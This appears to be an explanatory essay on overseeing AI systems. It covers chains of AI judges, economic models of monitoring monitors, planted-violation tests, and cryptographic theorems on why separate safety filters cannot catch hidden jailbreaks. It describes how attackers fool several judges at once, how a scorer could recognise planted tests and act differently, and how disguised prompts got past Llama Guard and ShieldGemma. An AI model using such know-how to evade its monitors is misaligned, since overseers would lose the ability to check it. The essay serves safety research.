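The formula treats $a$ and $b$ as fixed, but they are averages over a set of cases, and an attacker chooses the cases. If a scorer is wrong on 5% of ordinary cases even when its checker is right, an attacker who finds those cases can submit only those, making $a$ zero even if it was high in testing.

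The attacker can also look for cases that fool several levels at once, which lowers $b$. If $b$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while $a$ stays at 0.95, the settled value drops from 0.91 to 0.50. The top level also regains influence, because each step now multiplies it by 0.9 instead of 0.45. Reasoning judges have shown such shared errors. A policy trained against a small judge also deceived the larger judge that had taught the small one. A developer who had measured $a$ and $b$ only on ordinary outputs would see no reason to add a better check at the top, even though the chain needs one under this kind of attack.

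### Who guards the guardians

Economists have studied the regress with people in place of scorers. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), traces the question to the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. Plato had thought it absurd that guardians should need oversight. Hurwicz proposed a circle in which B monitors A, C monitors how B does so, and A monitors C.

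Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that arranging monitors in a circle encourages collusion, because each monitor has some control over the one who checks him. He then proves that an endless line of new monitors can fail too. In his model, monitors care only about money, investigations cost something and sometimes miss wrongdoing, and a monitor who catches the previous one can take a bribe to keep quiet.

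To prevent the culprit from bribing the monitor, the reward for exposing wrongdoing must be at least as large as the fine the culprit would pay. But a large reward tempts the monitor to make accusations without investigating. Only the threat of a larger fine deters that, so the next monitor needs a larger reward for exposing him. Suppose an investigation costs a tenth of the largest reward anyone can afford and finds wrongdoing half the time. Rewards must then grow by at least 5% per level, and would pass the limit within about 45 levels. If rewards have any upper limit, the incentives fail at the top level and then at each level below it, and nobody investigates honestly.

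Today's AI judges don't take bribes, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows that an endless chain of overseers can fail even when each one is watched. Strulovici concludes that such institutions need some people who behave ethically without being paid to, so they still depend on trusting someone.

### Testing the monitor with planted violations

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) makes the monitor accountable for monitoring. A 2010 version of the paper gives the example of a restaurant where Ann hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without looking, but if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count the money.

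Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage. Ann doesn't need a second inspector, because she knows what she took.

The size of the payments matters. Suppose Ann takes money on 1% of nights and nobody else ever does. With equal payments, Bob could report "no mismatch" every night and collect 99% of his wages. Under Rahman's formula, Bob instead earns \$100 for catching a planted mismatch and about \$1.01 for correctly reporting none. He then averages \$1 a night if he always gives the same report, and \$2 if he always counts correctly.

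Developers can grade a scorer in the same way, by adding the share of planted violations it catches to the share of harmless cases it passes. A scorer that labels every case "safe" gets 1 out of a possible 2, however rare violations are.

Rahman also addresses the regress, proving that the right payments can discourage a monitor from departing from his instructions in a way that changes the reports. If a departure would leave the pattern of reports the same whatever anyone else did, he still catches everything he would have caught, so nobody needs to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to any further departure from that behaviour, and the process ends because the monitor has only finitely many options.

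This is a principled end to the chain, but the condition "whatever anyone else did" is very demanding. A judge that catches every planted jailbreak by recognising a familiar phrase may behave exactly like a careful judge throughout the test, then miss a jailbreak without the phrase. Its shortcut doesn't count as undetectable in Rahman's sense, because a different test jailbreak would have exposed it.

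Airports already use planted tests, adding images of bombs to the screens that inspectors watch. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, mixes in images whose quality is already known. For a safety scorer, a developer could plant responses that specialists have examined in advance, including harmful-sounding ones with errors that make them useless. The specialists would then examine only a limited set of cases, which the developer could reuse as long as they stayed secret.

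Secrecy is also the weak point of Rahman's scheme, which fails if the worker told to break the rules warns the monitor. A scorer can detect planted cases without a warning if they look different from real ones or have leaked into its training data. It can then do well on the test and badly on real cases.

Planted tests also cover only the violations somebody thought to plant. If a scorer misses 10% of one kind of violation, 29 planted examples of that kind give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, but no number of them would reveal a weakness to a different kind of attack. The person who plants a violation knows the right verdict without asking another judge, so the chain has a principled end for planted cases. Relying on the scorer for attacks not yet invented is still a practical choice, and it requires new planted cases whenever someone discovers a new attack.

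## A theorem on what a separate safety filter cannot do

Planted violations can't show that a safety scorer would catch every kind of attack. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that if a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle exists, then for some models no filter that is separate from the model and faster than it can catch every kind of attack.

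Here, a filter is a safety scorer that can block text. A prompt filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. Developers usually choose a filter much smaller than the model because a large one would add cost and delay.

### The prompt-filter theorem

A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can lock quickly but nobody can open without doing a set amount of computation. The steps have to come one after another, so using many computers at once doesn't help.

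If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and an attacker whose prompts make the model produce harmful outputs, and no filter much faster than the model can tell these prompts from the innocent ones. The attacker hides a message in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and act on, and the filter can't detect that the prompt contains a message.

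Gluch presented a more precise version in a lecture at MIT, written up by Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*. If the model takes about $t$ steps for each piece of text it writes, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For every such filter,

$$\big|\Pr[\text{it flags a harmful prompt}] - \Pr[\text{it flags an innocent prompt}]\big| \le \delta$$

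where $\delta$ shrinks as the puzzle becomes more secure. With $\delta = 0.001$, a filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts flags at most 1.1% of the harmful ones. It could catch half of the attacks only by blocking about half of the innocent users.

The same model defeats every fast filter, including any that developers later harden through adversarial training. It also answers almost all innocent prompts exactly as the original model would, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem.

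"Much faster" is a stricter condition than it sounds. If the model takes a trillion steps, then with $\varepsilon = 0.9$ the filter can take at most about 63 billion, a sixteenth as many, and with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ only a million. The theorem guarantees that a suitable $\varepsilon$ exists but doesn't give its value, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular filter that takes a hundredth as many steps as its model is too weak.

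The theorem also counts consecutive steps rather than parameters. The version published in 2026, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, compares Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, with much larger models such as GPT-5. Size is only a rough guide to whether the theorem applies, because a small filter that reasoned for as long as the model might fall outside it.

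### When the filter reads the output

In the first theorem, the model's harmful answer is in plain text, so an output filter could still catch it. The second theorem, which also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, concerns answers whose harm is hidden. For every model, there is a second model of similar speed and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. A filter counts as efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the model's, so the theorem also covers filters stronger than the model.

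However, the proof constructs the measure of harm as well as the model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain clients be excluded. In the proof itself, the harm is hidden inside a puzzle that takes exponentially longer to open than the model takes to run. No ordinary user could open that puzzle either. If a user could open one in a day, a filter that spent a day on it could too. The 2026 version makes the comparison with the user explicit, concluding that output filters fail when they have less computing power than whoever uses the output.

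The 2025 version also proves two results about prompt filters in which the model cooperates with the attacker.

| The filter reads | The proof constructs | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A model and an attacker | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | A model and an attacker that share a secret | All efficient filters | One-way functions exist |
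| Prompts | A model with a public key, and an attacker that uses it | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption exists |
| Outputs | A model and a measure of harm | All efficient filters | Time-lock puzzles exist |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography depends on them.

A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit on rewriting, but only for edits that a hidden watermark in the text could survive. No known watermark provably survives every edit, so the result doesn't rule out a filter that rewrites prompts thoroughly.

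### A weaker filter or an equal one

The obvious response to the first theorem is to give the filter as much computing power as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't rule out such a filter, though attackers might still fool it with inputs designed for it. Ball and colleagues object that people could then train such a filter and use it in place of the untrusted model. They add that "the question arises of how to align the filter itself", a problem Gluch calls recursion in a lecture.

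A developer must therefore choose between a much weaker filter, which leaves room for attacks it can't detect, and an equally powerful one, which needs its own check. If that check is another, much weaker filter, it also leaves room for attacks it can't detect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested in 2016 that a checking agent must be more powerful, in some subtle sense, than the agent it checks. For hidden prompts, the theorem gives "more powerful" one precise meaning, which is having enough time to repeat the model's computation, though extra time doesn't make a filter trustworthy.

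The argument against filters that use as much computing time as the model is weaker than the theorem about faster filters. Such a filter could still be easier to trust than the model, because it only has to answer yes or no and doesn't need access to tools or the internet. It also doesn't have to be good enough to replace the model, since recognising a dangerous plan may take less skill than writing a useful one. People would still have to check the filter, but on a narrower question. Cost is a stronger objection, because running two equally large models costs roughly twice as much as running one.

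Ball and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. One suggested use is monitoring AI agents. Bengio's group accepts that the monitor must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent. One possible answer is that the agent can act, while the Scientist AI is designed not to.

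The theorem doesn't contradict the interactive proofs behind debate, because a filter can't question the model and has to decide based only on the text it receives.

### Some model is not every model

The theorem is that every honest model has a malicious version that fast filters can't protect. Marinov and Fitzgerald state that it doesn't prove an arbitrary deployed model is open to jailbreaks. Any user could trigger the malicious version without sharing a secret with it, but somebody must first have built the model to look for hidden puzzles and obey them, or training must somehow have produced that behaviour. The theorem is therefore narrower than the claim in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), which reports that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

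Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body often can't see inside the model, so it needs a filter that works for any model, and one counterexample shows that no fast filter does. This is convincing for a regulator that has to oversee models it doesn't trust. But a developer with an honestly trained model needs a filter that works only for that model, and the theorem doesn't rule one out.

The 2025 version also concedes that the constructed model may be contrived, but argues that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. Its example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed a theoretical edge case until attackers used it in 2016 to steal more than \$60 million. The example is a good reason not to dismiss a weakness because it looks artificial, but a single case can't show how often such weaknesses matter.

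The 2026 version adds small experiments with two public filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts as written. When the researchers disguised the prompts so that reading them took extra work, it let through 66% to 88%, depending on the disguise. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the original prompts and 78% to 92% of the disguised ones.

These results show that disguises can get past filters, but not that a lack of computing power was the reason. The filters may have seen little disguised text in training. Llama Guard also passed 59% of a small Llama model's answers to the undisguised prompts that had got through. Some of those answers may have been harmless. Llama Guard has 8 billion parameters and the model has 3 billion, so being smaller than the model can't explain why it passed any harmful ones.

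Fairoze and colleagues later developed an attack, inspired by the theorem, that worked on commercial systems including Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Quanta Magazine says the attack got past filters that weren't powerful enough to decode the requests, while Ball and colleagues say it defeated safeguards inside the models. If Ball and colleagues are right, the attack shows a limit to their own conclusion that judgment can't be separated from intelligence. The models had enough computing power to read the hidden requests and still complied, so putting the judgment inside the model wasn't sufficient.

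### Whether the assumption still holds

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. The original design, from 1996, relies on a long calculation with the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, and cryptographers conjecture that nobody else can. Guan and Montgomery, in *On Sequential Functions and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, observe that functions that resist parallel computing have received little theoretical study, despite their wide use in blockchains. Peikert and Tang, in *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work*, broke a related assumption that other cryptographers had proposed in 2023 for proving that someone has done a long calculation.

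Several results from late 2026 raise questions about the puzzles too. One is the refutation, described in Cook (2026), *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, of the hypothesis that a basic logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Ball and colleagues don't list this hypothesis among their assumptions for time-lock puzzles. Their theorem also needs one-way functions, and *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* had given conditions under which the hypothesis would guarantee a form of them. The refutation removes the premise of that argument, but it doesn't show that one-way functions don't exist.

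The new findings about RSA encryption are more relevant to the 1996 design, because factoring the number in a puzzle would reveal the shortcut. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys but says that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. So the findings give no reason to doubt puzzles that use numbers of at least 2048 bits.

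A powerful enough quantum computer would break the 1996 design at any practical size. Newer puzzles rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers hope these problems resist quantum computers. In late 2026, Anthropic announced a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices. According to *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026), the attack would need a far more powerful quantum computer than any that exists and has no practical effect today. It does give some reason to be less confident in the long-term security of any puzzle that depends on structured lattices.

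Zvi (2026) adds in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that OpenAI and Anthropic have made other, unpublished findings, which led the US National Security Agency to urge a move to newer encryption. Outsiders can't tell whether these findings affect time-lock puzzles until the findings are public.

If the puzzles turned out not to exist, the first theorem would lose its proof, but that wouldn't make weak filters reliable. The version with a shared secret would still hold if one-way functions exist, and for a single hidden prompt it holds without any assumption.

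### What access to the model's internals would add

Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to models' weights, and that developers should spend at least as much on safety as on capability. The theorems support these recommendations only in part. They don't rule out a prompt filter that uses half as much compute as the model, and they don't guarantee that an output filter would work with any feasible amount of compute. Knowing the weights also wouldn't help a fast filter that reads only the prompt, because the model in the first theorem contains no secret and the filter would still lack the time to solve the puzzle.

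Access could also let an auditor find the hidden behaviour by examining the model before release, or let a monitor read the activations as the model runs. The monitor might not need much computing power, because the model would already have solved the puzzle.

The theorems don't show that either method would work, and a malicious developer could try to disguise the activations too. A monitor might also miss kinds of hidden behaviour it wasn't trained on, as the Auditor in Adversarial Reward Auditing did with unfamiliar exploits.
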